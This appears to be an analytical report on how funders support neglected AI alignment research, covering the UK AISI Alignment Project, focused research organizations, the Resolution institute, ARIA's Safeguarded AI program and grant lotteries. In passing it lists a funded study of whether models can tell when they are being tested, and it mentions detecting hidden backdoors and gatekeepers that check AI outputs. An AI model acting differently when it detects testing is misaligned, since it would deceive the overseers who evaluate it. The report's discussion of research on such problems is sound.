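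UK AISI shortlisted 101 of at least 800 applicants (about 13%) at the first stage and then funded 60 of them, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The short first form is therefore the greater risk for someone with an unusual idea. The published timetable allowed seven days between the deadline and the first-stage results, so if the institute kept to it, staff had to process more than 110 applications a day.

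A short first stage saves applicants a lot of time. If an expression of interest takes two days and a day of a researcher's time costs £500, the 740 unsuccessful applicants lost about £740,000 worth of work on them, less than 3% of the money awarded. If they had each spent 20 days on a full application, the loss would have been £7.4 million, more than a quarter of the awards.

But short applications favor ideas that reviewers already understand. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words. An applicant who wants to test a new method of catching hidden backdoors can assume that the reader knows why this matters and use all 300 words to describe the method. Someone proposing a new mathematical account of agency also has to explain the problem, and may have 50 words left for the plan. A funder could let applicants attach an existing paper or post, or have a specialist read every application that the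 first reviewer couldn't understand.

UK AISI scored applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether the results would be "actionable", and whether the team seemed likely to deliver. The innovation criterion explicitly favored work that went beyond small improvements, which helps unconventional proposals. But disfavored theory often does badly on the last two criteria, because "actionable" meant clear, tangible outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy or safer systems, and UK AISI judged teams partly on their track records.

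Here is an invented case in which reviewers score each criterion out of five.

| Criterion | New theory of agency | Better test of a known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 3 | 5 |
| Innovation | 5 | 2 |
| Actionability | 2 | 5 |
| Team | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 21 |

If the criteria count equally, the familiar project wins, even though the funder announced the call to support underrated work. A funder can avoid this by using feasibility, actionability and team as minimum standards, then ranking the proposals that meet them on relevance and innovation. If each proposal needs at least 2 on all three standards, both pass, and the theory wins by 10 to 6. More of the funded projects will fail under this approach, and the funder has to be comfortable with that before it starts.

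### Help with the full proposal

Every shortlisted applicant worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the plan, the budget and the explanation of how the work could matter. This is probably the most useful part of the process for outsiders, because a good economist, for example, may have a strong idea but not know which alignment problem it could solve.

A sponsor can also lead an applicant to make a strange proposal more conventional. UK AISI had a separate panel make the final assessment, so applicants didn't depend on one person's opinion, but they could still change their plans to please the sponsor. The simplest check is to send the panel the original expression of interest along with the final proposal and ask whether anything valuable was lost.

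The choice of advisers also favors some directions. UK AISI names seven experts who guide the fund's research focus, including specialists in machine learning, cognitive science and theoretical computer science. Two of them, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, endorsed the fund because they want provable guarantees of alignment, so work related to guaranteed-safe AI has at least two sympathetic advisers. None of the seven is known mainly for agent foundations.

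Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria, which can give an unusual proposal several chances at funding, much as regrantors' separate budgets do. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, committed $1 million and chose to support four Canadian projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

OpenAI joined by contributing $7.5 million. According to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money went to proposals that reviewers had already vetted and did not influence the selection. At the average grant size, that pays for about 12 more projects. OpenAI wanted to support "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale. This is the insurance argument for small bets, and it is striking coming from a company that relies on those methods, although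 the grant is tiny compared with what OpenAI spends on AI.

A smaller funder could use the same approach. The first round left 41 shortlisted proposals without a grant. The applicants had already developed them with expert help, so a philanthropist could ask UK AISI to pass on an offer to read them. This would be far cheaper than running another call, and the 41 may well include good proposals that lost points for lacking an immediate use.

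### What the money went to

UK AISI and the recipients have described several of the awards in some detail.

| Project | Recipients | What they will study |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a nonprofit | an AI that judges hypotheses and has as little agency as possible |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | how incentives, information and memory shape an AI system's behavior |
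| Precision optimisation | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | a training method whose outcomes are easier to predict |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy | how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences |
| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | whether models can tell when someone is testing them |

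The last project is on a mainstream topic, and its grant pays five researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). The others show what outside disciplines can add. Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. One of their questions is what happens if designers make an AI system deliberately forget. The two projects involving Van Roy bring in researchers from statistics and engineering, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

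These six are a poor sample of the 60, since UK AISI picked three of them to illustrate the fund's range and universities publicized the others. But they suggest that a grant can bring new people into alignment without helping its neglected directions. An economist who takes up an alignment question may open a new direction, which is valuable, but does little for an existing direction with three people in it. Of the six, only Scientist AI is clearly close to one of the four example directions, guaranteed-safe AI. Van Roy's project addresses a question that agent foundations researchers would recognize, though he may answer it with entirely different tools.

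Scientist AI is also fairly well known. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the world's best-known AI researchers and one of the Alignment Project's seven advisers. Overlaps like this are common in small fields, but the institute should publish how it handled the conflict, especially because applicants without such connections might otherwise assume that his role influenced the decision.

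### Whether the call will continue

When UK AISI announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. Its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", although the institute still expects to run other academic grant programs.

Some of the people behind the project have also left. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. Alex Holness-Tofts led the project's strategy and operations, according to his MATS page (*Alex Holness-Tofts*), and is now a co-founder of Resolution, the nonprofit that began as Sequent. These departures may not have caused the change of plan, but they make the program harder to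 restart.

The Foresight Institute also changed its call in 2025, announcing that it was shifting the program's focus and would fund only a small number of exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. A researcher who had spent the summer preparing a neurotechnology proposal would have faced a much higher standard than the spring call's.

A single round is especially wasteful when the goal is to attract newcomers. An economist who spends the first year learning about alignment is most useful in the second and third years, when her grant runs out. Her graduate students will notice if there is no obvious source of money for their projects. Myers found that the effects of a grant faded even at the NIH, which has far more money and runs calls regularly. A funder with $6 million would probably do better to announce three yearly rounds of $2 million than to spend it all at once, as long as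 it sets the money aside at the start so that a change of staff or priorities can't cancel the last two.

### Topics that nobody thought to list

A call for proposals can list only topics the funder has already thought of. If an important new direction fits none of them, the researcher who thought of it may never apply, and reviewers may reject her proposal if she does. Open applications avoid this problem, which is part of EA Funds' argument for them.

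The funders in this section tried to leave some room for work they hadn't listed. UK AISI accepts projects that address none of its listed problems, as long as they address one of its two broad questions, which are how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas but gave priority to proposals within them. The Foresight Institute rejects anything outside its four areas and sets a significantly higher bar for unlisted work inside them.

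An "other" category does little good if its proposals need higher scores than the rest to be funded. Open Philanthropy's new moonshots area was nearly as open as a category can be, since it invited entirely new agendas. But Open Philanthropy marked it with a dagger, advising applicants to try something else if they could. Some of the people best placed to propose a new agenda would have followed that advice, because they had a more conventional project also worth funding.

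Inviting outside disciplines answers the objection better. UK AISI could fund research on deliberate forgetting as an alignment tool without having thought of the idea itself. It only had to guess that economists who study information might have something to offer. Such calls still leave out ideas from fields the funder didn't invite, and ideas from within alignment that the funder has heard of and dismissed. Most disfavored directions are in the second group.

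A funder could set aside a fixed share of its money for unlisted and low-rated topics and have a different evaluator award it. In a fund the size of the Alignment Project, a 15% share would be about £4 million, enough for nine average-sized grants or 40 grants of £100,000. The main reviewers would have no reason to hold these proposals to a higher standard, because rejecting them would not free any money for favored proposals.

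## Focused research organizations and large institutes

A call for proposals mostly funds people who keep their existing jobs. Some research needs a full-time team working on one problem for years, and if no university or company will host it, a funder may have to help create a new organization.

The focused research organization (FRO) is one design for this. Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone, who had both tried to start large brain-mapping projects, proposed it in a 2020 policy memo. A year later, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps launch FROs. The nonprofit has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, according to its *About us* page.

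Resolution and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program also concentrate money, but in different ways.

| | Typical FRO | Resolution | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $20–50 million | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | £59 million |
| Duration | three to seven years | no end date | mid-2024 to the end of 2027 |
| People | 10–30 full-time staff | 40–80 staff planned by mid-2028 | a small core team that pays outside groups |
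| Purpose | remove one research bottleneck | pursue several theory-led approaches to alignment | build tools for mathematical guarantees |

### How an FRO works

*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) describes FROs as nonprofit start-ups. One of them, E11 Bio, is trying to make mapping a brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

An FRO with 20 people and $30 million for five years spends $6 million a year, or $300,000 per person. Its yearly cost is 20 times that in the earlier option value example, so under the same assumptions the gain from a reversal would have to exceed $600 million instead of $30 million. Very few disfavored directions could meet that threshold on option value alone, so a funder should judge an FRO mainly by what it is likely to produce.

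Convergent's staff look for ideas, check them with experts and introduce the founders to possible donors, but Convergent doesn't pay for FROs itself. Convergent Research's *Get involved* invites donors with $10 million or more to anchor a new FRO. A donor with $1 million can join an existing anchor donor, or pay a founding team to test its plan full-time. About $60,000 covers a workshop and a white paper on what FROs could do for a field, which is a sensible first step for a funder who isn't sure that a direction needs an FRO.

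Many early FRO proposals copied the fixed numerical targets that DARPA, the US military's research agency, writes into its contracts. These worked badly because nobody could predict the right targets years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick now advise teams to keep one long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also recommend go/no-go points, where a team tests the project's premise and may stop early. Few small theory grants include such points, but they are worth adding wherever a researcher can name a result that would change her mind.

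Founders also plan from the start what will happen to their tools when the funding ends. A foundation, a government body or a company might take them over. In an interview with the Federation of American Scientists (*NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*), Marblestone says a small number of FROs have already become new nonprofits. In the same interview, Rodriques treats the usual five years as a guideline and thinks a project that needs three or seven years should have them.

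The fixed term makes FROs easier to fund, because a donor doesn't have to support them forever. It is less suited to sustaining a research direction. Convergent expects the staff to find good jobs afterwards as experts in a new field, and they probably will, but the team may then scatter. Whatever the FRO leaves behind therefore has to be good enough for other people to use without the team's help.

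### Which directions suit one

Convergent's criteria suggest a three-part test. The founders should be able to name one bottleneck whose removal would help many other researchers. Removing it should require engineers working together, since otherwise a university lab could do the job. The output has to be something others can use, such as software or a dataset.

Agent foundations is currently a poor fit for a focused research organization (FRO). Its bottleneck is that nobody has found the right definitions, and 20 engineers with quarterly goals are unlikely to find them. Tom Kalil, then at the philanthropic organization Schmidt Futures, said that FROs tend to work best when a problem doesn't need "massive conceptual advances" (Tyton Partners' *How Schmidt Futures is Innovating Philanthropic Funding for Scientific Advancement (Part 2)* (2023)). When nobody knows how to solve a problem, he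 would support many people in many labs and hope that one of them has the insight. Agent foundations has too few people for that, but the same reasoning favors several independent grants over one large team.

Mathematical work can still have an engineering bottleneck. An FRO now develops Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Convergent's founders identified Lean early as useful infrastructure, even though much of mathematics needs only pen and paper. Agent foundations might need something similar once its researchers agree on enough definitions to build a shared library of results. An FRO that started now would have to guess which definitions will last.

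Guaranteed-safe AI does much better on the test. Engineers can already prove that some small, important programs meet their specifications, but the work increases sharply with program size. This is a clear bottleneck, and reducing it requires people who can build databases, proof checkers and interfaces, all of which other researchers could use. An FRO probably couldn't decide what "safe" should mean for an AI acting in the open world, a conceptual problem on which the direction's larger promise depends.

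A research direction can also benefit from a focused research organization created for another purpose. For example, E11 Bio is working to lower the cost of mapping brains, and cheaper brain maps could help researchers in brain-like AGI safety.

### Results so far, and no alignment FRO

Convergent had launched ten FROs by the time of the FAS interview. Marblestone credited them with the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets and a global atlas of how well adding alkaline material to the ocean would work. One had improved the cost-performance of protein analysis 27-fold. He said software from another FRO underpinned a new industry of AI for mathematics. The US National Science Foundation now plans to spend up to $1 billion on independent labs, which suggests people in government find the idea persuasive.

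All of these results come from the model's founders, and there seems to be no independent evaluation. A good one would have to compare the results with what the same scientists would have built in universities or companies with the same money. Rodriques called the model "still an experiment", and the Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* describes many of the new research organizations outside universities as too young to have clear results.

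No FRO devoted to alignment appears to exist. Convergent and ARIA came fairly close to creating one when they invited FRO ideas on several topics, including mathematics for safe AI. They received nearly 100 applications and chose five teams for a six-month residency. One team worked on hardware for trustworthy AI, according to Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*, but that was closer to AI governance than to alignment.

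ARIA then funded two of the other teams. Its *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced £14 million for Meridial, which will track connections between neurons in living animals, and £7 million for Echo Labs, which will forecast changes in ecosystems.

More proposals may be coming. Convergent Research's *AI Partner*, a 2026 job advertisement, sought someone to build a portfolio of projects that make society more resilient to AI, with formal verification among the possible topics. Atlas Computing is recruiting founders to take on neglected AI risks and hopes each will leave with an initial grant of about $10 million (Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder*). The first group of founders will work on securing AI infrastructure. Atlas's chief executive has also been designing an FRO connected with formal verification (Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*).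 Most of this work would protect the world from misused or misaligned AI, and little of it is about aligning the AI itself.

### Resolution's case for one large institute

Resolution (formerly Sequent) has no single bottleneck to remove and no closing date. It looks a little like a proposal that Convergent turns down, to put 20 of the best researchers in a building and let them pursue their own blue-sky projects. Convergent objects only that this wastes what is special about an FRO. Rodriques regards open-ended institutes as a separate and legitimate kind of lab, better suited to unplanned discoveries.

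Resolution's founders want good reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will behave well in situations nobody can safely test. Some of these reasons might come from a better science of how neural networks learn, or from a proof that a training method, given enough training and data, reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions. They don't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

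They admit that no single approach they know of is highly likely to succeed, which is why they want several. Their list of promising areas covers much of alignment theory:

- scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors
- learning theory, including singular learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which are attempts to explain mechanistically what a model knows and to estimate the chance of rare behavior
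- game theory, including agent foundations
- personas, or simple patterns underlying how a model behaves

Brain-like AGI safety isn't on the list, though the founders invite people to suggest areas they have missed.

The main argument for a single organization is that partial successes in different areas can complete each other. In work on debate between AI systems, for example, game theorists might show that honest arguments win once both debaters have settled into a stable pattern of play. That result is useless if training never leads the debaters to that pattern, and learning theorists might be able to determine whether it does.

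The founders' collaboration is another example. Timaeus's work might reveal when to intervene during training to change a model's behavior, but it can't determine what that behavior should be. Research on oversight might do that. Separate groups could also work this out together, but more slowly. If they exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get six exchanges.

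This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the experience of two teams that had already decided to merge. The earlier evidence on university research groups gave less support to the idea that larger size helps.

A stronger reason for an institute to be large is the cost of automation. Resolution plans to use AI systems heavily for mathematics and experiments, which requires engineers and a lot of computing. AI companies may also refuse to share their newest models with groups that lack strong security. Suppose adequate security costs $3 million a year. That is $50,000 per person for an institute of 60, but $600,000 per person for a group of five, which would probably go without it.

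To keep the areas distinct, Resolution will have a handful of research directors with substantial autonomy over their teams' direction, hiring and culture. All will report to Geoffrey Irving. The founders say the final portfolio will depend on which directors join, so a disfavored direction needs a senior person willing to lead it there, and many of these directions have no one senior to spare.

### What the founders concede

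Experienced researchers who can lead a new team are already scarce, and Resolution's founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually do, though less than AI companies once equity is counted. A small organization that loses its only senior theorist to Resolution may not recover. Her research direction can survive if she continues it there, but outsiders lose a place to pursue it differently.

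A second problem is that Resolution does not currently plan to hire or train people who need substantial mentoring, which its founders say could hurt newcomers' opportunities. It could also hurt research directions that depend on a few teachers. If one of those teachers joins Resolution and stops taking students, the direction will have fewer future researchers even though it has more money.

The founders reply that they are talking to other organizations that would focus on training people, and they ask for ideas about postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. They intend to publish openly and quickly, and to share their automation tools where security allows. They promise to argue for smaller organizations when they speak to funders. These plans are sincere enough, but most depend on goodwill, and an institute under pressure to show results could easily postpone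 them.

The regranting budget is more definite. At the launch, the founders said only that they might explore regranting. The grant from Coefficient Giving now includes a small budget for it, which they plan to spend on alignment research outside Resolution and on shared community infrastructure. They haven't disclosed the amount. If it were 2% of the $108 million base, it would be $2.16 million, slightly more than Manifund's regrantors gave in their whole 2025 cycle. The people in charge of the budget will tend to favor the same theories as Resolution, though, so someone else should have a say in how it is spent.

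Pressure toward uniformity is harder to fix. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical. Independence also makes it easier to warn others if they find only obstacles. But they recognize that research inside Resolution could narrow in the same way, as urgent work crowds out the rest. Their remedies are the autonomous directors, a culture that treats research as a portfolio from the start, and support for other independent groups.

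As a rough illustration, suppose five separate groups each have an independent 10% chance of an important success, which gives a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If working in one institute raises each team's chance to 14%, the combined chance rises to 53%. But if there is also a 23% chance that the whole institute fails, because its leaders fall out, its funder leaves or everyone drifts into the same project, the combined chance falls back to 41%. A merger is clearly better than five groups that talk to each other often only if mixing ideas helps a lot or the institute is quite unlikely to fail.

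The founders are also unsure that automated research will work in time. AI systems make mistakes, and their misjudgments about which theorem or experiment is worth pursuing are very hard to catch. Combining proofs with experiments is sensible because it gives the founders two ways to filter out false progress. If these two filters aren't enough, much of the case for an institute of this size fails.

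### Larger grants and a single funder

Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with the founders. This was its largest AI safety grant ever, and it fits a wider change in how the funder works. Coefficient Giving reports that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

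Its staff also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together with Resolution's grant, these total about $300 million, roughly 13 times what the three small open funds expect to give in 2026.

Larger grants aren't necessarily bad for disfavored research. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. In 2025 the same funder had warned applicants that new agendas for aligning superintelligence would face a high bar, but a year later it made its biggest AI safety bet on an institute organized around theory. Some of the areas involved had never been out of favor, and Irving's reputation probably mattered a lot. Still, funders' views of theory can evidently improve within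 a year, and small bets are meant to prepare for that kind of change.

The drawback is that each decision now affects much more research. Coefficient doesn't have the staff to split the $160 million into grants of $150,000, which would mean making more than 1,000 of them. By making one grant, it leaves those choices to Irving and his directors. If they consider a theorist unpromising, she may find that the largest funder regards her field as already covered.

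About a third of the money, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't measure whether the theories are working. An institute could hire 60 excellent people, use all its computing and still be no closer to a guarantee. Coefficient may well have other ways of checking, but it would be useful for it to also publish a list of results that would lead it to close or shrink a research area.

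Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at first, though the founders hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they can show success. If the institute grew to 60 people and spent $600,000 a year on each, including computing, it would spend $36 million a year, and the base grant would last three years. If Coefficient's priorities changed in the second year, several theoretical directions could lose their main employer at once, and the small groups their researchers had left to join Resolution might no longer exist. Convergent advises FROs to raise as much as possible at the start, ideally from a mix of funders, because raising money halfway through is so hard.

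Another philanthropist could insure against this by spending $900,000 a year, less than 1% of the base grant, on three two-person teams that work on the same directions outside Resolution. The teams would make slower progress than the institute, but they would still exist if it closed.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA made a concentrated bet on a minority approach two years before Resolution existed. Its Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a mathematically minded software engineer who had spent years working out how proofs could make AI trustworthy. The plan was to develop mathematical tools, train specialized AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in fields such as energy and supply chains.

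The demonstrations also had a political purpose. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the program was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's outputs against a formal specification. That would have made guaranteed-safe AI a practical alternative to trusting the model.

In late 2025 ARIA was about to choose one team to train the specialized systems over the following two years. Dalrymple had come to think he would probably select nobody, because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary skills anyway. He hadn't realized he could stop the competition so close to its deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

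ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work, nearly a third of the budget, into the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. Dalrymple became an adviser. His replacement as director was Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

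The updated plan of May 2026 drops the political goal almost entirely, since Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software with proofs that it works as specified. This has some precedent in an earlier DARPA program, where verified software held up against repeated attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA was inviting teams to build or attack verified systems until July 1.

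Much of the direction has therefore survived. ARIA has committed all the money for tools, and the researchers are still working. But the program no longer tests the idea that made it an approach to alignment. Proving that an AI wrote a correct firewall doesn't show that the AI can safely run a power grid, let alone that it shares anyone's goals. The new plan partly depends on frontier models staying reasonably steerable through 2030, which Ammann lists as an open question.

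The change was probably right given the evidence ARIA had. Spending £18 million to train systems that would be obsolete by the time they were finished would have been a poor use of the money, and a fund with dozens of separate contracts could not have redirected it nearly as fast. But ARIA could act quickly because it had so few people to convince. Teams that had spent weeks on their applications lost that work, and a philanthropist who still believes in the gatekeeper idea should now ask whether anyone is being paid to develop it.

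The program ends in 2027, and Ammann has not yet settled who will maintain the tools afterwards. Open-source software soon becomes hard to use if nobody fixes it. Two maintainers at $150,000 each would cost $300,000 a year, which a small funder could easily afford. The best time to arrange this is before the current staff leave.

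## Lotteries among proposals judged good enough to fund

In grants, calls for proposals and institutes, somebody chooses what to fund, and that person may share the field's low opinion of a disfavored direction. Partial randomization leaves that person fewer choices to make, because a lottery picks some or all of the winners.

### What reviewers can't tell apart

Reviewers are better at separating good proposals from bad ones than at separating good from very good. A 2023 review for UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, concluded that panels reliably identify the best applications and the unsuitable ones but tend to be arbitrary in the "upper-midfield". Davies and Ingram cite it in *Sceptics and champions* (2025), their account of a small lottery at the University of Leeds. If the relative ranking of the 10th and 25th proposals is mostly chance, a funder loses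 little by drawing lots between them, and the panel no longer has to debate it.

A bias against novelty would hurt disfavored directions more than noise, which would help them about as often as it harmed them. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals and found that they gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. A theory of agency could get low scores from most reviewers because they would find it strange, and from the few specialists because they would see its gaps.

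Newer evidence comes from 1000 Ideas, the Austrian Science Fund's (FWF) program for unconventional basic research. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), reviewers likewise said they judged proposals from their own field more harshly because they could see the limits.

The evaluators also measured how wide a mix of fields each applicant's earlier papers drew on. Among proposals that never entered the lottery, those from applicants one standard deviation above average on this measure were about 2 percentage points less likely to be funded. That is a large gap in a program that funds about 9% of applications. It is also surprising, because the FWF had asked its reviewers to look for unconventional ideas and had hidden the applicants' names from them. But the measure describes past papers, not the proposals, so the gap is only indirect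 evidence of bias.

### Where to put the draw

Funders have placed the draw at different points in the process:

- **Among all fundable proposals.** Fellows of the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, check applications for its small grants against a quality threshold. The Academy then draws the winners from those that pass.
- **Only for ties.** The panel ranks proposals as usual and draws lots among those it can't separate at the cutoff.
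- **After funding the best outright.** The FWF's jury picks some winners directly, and the FWF draws about as many again from the other proposals that the jury called worthy of funding.
- **Before review.** A German foundation draws 500 short outlines and invites only those applicants to write full proposals.

The choice matters a great deal for disfavored directions. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can fund 15. Forty pass the threshold, including six from disfavored directions, and reviewers rank all six in the bottom half of the 40.

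| Design | Disfavored winners, on average | Chance that none wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with no draw | 0 | 100% |
| Best 12 funded, last three drawn from eight tied proposals ranked 13th to 20th | 0 | 100% |
| Best eight funded, seven drawn from the other 32 | 1.3 | 20% |
| All 15 drawn from the 40 | 2.25 | 5% |

In the full draw, each proposal has a 15 in 40 chance of winning, or 37.5%, so on average 2.25 of the six win. The chance that all six are among the 25 losers is 25/40 × 24/39 × 23/38 × 22/37 × 21/36 × 20/35, which is just under 5%.

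Using a lottery only to break ties doesn't help disfavored proposals here, because none scores high enough to tie. Yet many people the Austrian evaluators consulted would accept a lottery only as a tie-breaker. A funder could easily adopt this mildest version, believe it had made a bold change, and still fund the same directions as before.

A draw before review doesn't remove the panel's preferences either, since the same people still rank the remaining proposals. It could help indirectly by giving them more time to read, because a quick reading can put an unfamiliar proposal at a much greater disadvantage than a familiar one. If the Alignment Project had drawn 200 of its 800 applications and read only those, staff would have had to process fewer than 30 a day to meet the published timetable, instead of more than 110.

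### Getting in and staying in

A lottery is a good way for a new team to get its first grant. A team that passes the threshold three years in a row, with a 37.5% chance in each year's draw, has a 76% chance of winning at least once.

A lottery is a bad way to keep a team going. If a team needs a one-year award and then two renewals from the same kind of draw, its chance of getting all three is 0.375 × 0.375 × 0.375, or about 5%. On average, only 0.3 of the six disfavored teams in the example would be funded for three years without a break.

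Longer awards would make continuous funding more likely. For the same yearly spending, the funder could make five new three-year awards each year instead of 15 one-year awards. Each team's chance of three unbroken years of funding would then be 5 in 40, or 12.5%, more than twice as high as with one-year awards. But the chance that a given round funds no disfavored team would rise from 5% to 42%.

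Leeds avoided the problem by exempting renewals from its draw. Six teams that had received pilot funding the year before applied for follow-on grants, and the five that met the quality criteria received them without a lottery. Renewing grants on merit seems better for most small bets, provided the people judging the renewals are open to the research direction.

### Who applies

The clearest effect of lotteries so far is an increase in applicants. The British Academy began its trial in 2022 and has extended it to 2028. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 600 people applied per round before the trial and more than 1,100 in the latest round.

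Some of that growth might have happened without the lottery. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) tests this by comparing the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programs. It attributes roughly 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. One of the paper's three authors works for the Academy, but the comparison is sensible.

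The Academy's own figures suggest that the awards became more diverse mainly because the applicants did.

| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers, share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British researchers, share of awards | 2% | 3% |

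Before the change, each group's share of awards was below its share of applications, and the gap was the same afterwards. If the draw had removed a bias in how the Academy chose among good proposals, the gap should have narrowed. It might not narrow if most of the bias is in deciding which proposals meet the threshold, which people still do.

However, if the Academy made the same number of awards as before, growth from 600 to 1,100 applicants would cut the average applicant's chance of an award by about 45%.

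Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education made applying much easier by first asking only for an outline of at most 1,500 characters. Only applicants who won the lottery wrote a full proposal, which then went to reviewers. Applications from women rose by 10%, and the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%. The researchers estimated that the process cost 68% less than a conventional one, counting the time of applicants, reviewers and staff.

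That study compares the program before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the result. The short outline may also matter more than the lottery. Finn Luebber, a co-author of the study, pointed out that people need a lot of resources and confidence to write 40 pages for a 2% chance. An independent researcher who expects reviewers to dislike her approach faces the same problem.

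A lottery doesn't always attract more applicants. Leeds received 35 applications in the year before its draw and 32 in the year of the draw. Of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire, three said the element of chance had put them off and none said it had encouraged them. In Austria, only 48% of the unsuccessful applicants surveyed had known about the lottery when they applied, so it could hardly have influenced the rest.

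None of these studies measured whether more people applied with disfavored ideas. Demographic diversity is a poor substitute for that measure, since new applicants from any background may propose conventional projects.

### What gets funded

The 1000 Ideas program offers the most detailed evidence on what a lottery selects. By 2025 it had received 1,135 applications and made 107 awards, mostly of about €150,000 for up to two years. Two members of the FWF's scientific board score each application from 1 to 5. Applications with high average scores go to two members of an international jury, who discuss the best of them at a meeting. The board then draws the lottery winners using sealed letters, and nobody tells grantees whether they were chosen or drawn by lot.

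Vingre and colleagues conclude that the draw shifted funding toward more exploratory researchers. Among proposals in the lottery, applicants one standard deviation higher on the mix-of-fields measure were about 10 percentage points more likely to win, while those one standard deviation higher on past citations were about 16 percentage points less likely to win. Anete Vingre repeats the conclusion in *Funding high-risk research*, a short article about the evaluation.

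But a fair draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so it can't favor interdisciplinary researchers or any other kind. If the winners had broader publication records than the losers, that was probably luck, and the evaluators warn that few proposals reached the lottery. A draw can change what gets funded only by replacing the choices the jury would otherwise have made, and the evaluation does not show what those choices were.

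The survey results even point slightly the other way. Among applicants the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their project was risky, with a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first group had only 30 people and the second 39, so the difference between those two could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that a jury with clear instructions to look for bold ideas can find some without a lottery.

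A funder could answer the question with little extra work by having its panel secretly rank the lottery pool before the draw. Comparing the winners with the panel's top choices would show which projects the lottery had added and which it had displaced. After a few rounds, the funder would also know whether the panel's favorites did better than the rest.

### What the money achieves

Funders can also use lotteries to measure what grants accomplish. Researchers who win a fair draw are on average the same as those who lose it, so any later difference between the groups is due to the grant or to chance.

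New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations, but the study was too small to be precise. Its results are consistent with winners publishing anywhere from a third fewer papers to 39% more.

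This test compared applicants who won money with those who didn't, so it can't show whether a lottery chooses better or worse than a panel. It supports the earlier suspicion that studies of university grants exaggerate how much the money adds, since the losers published about as much as the winners.

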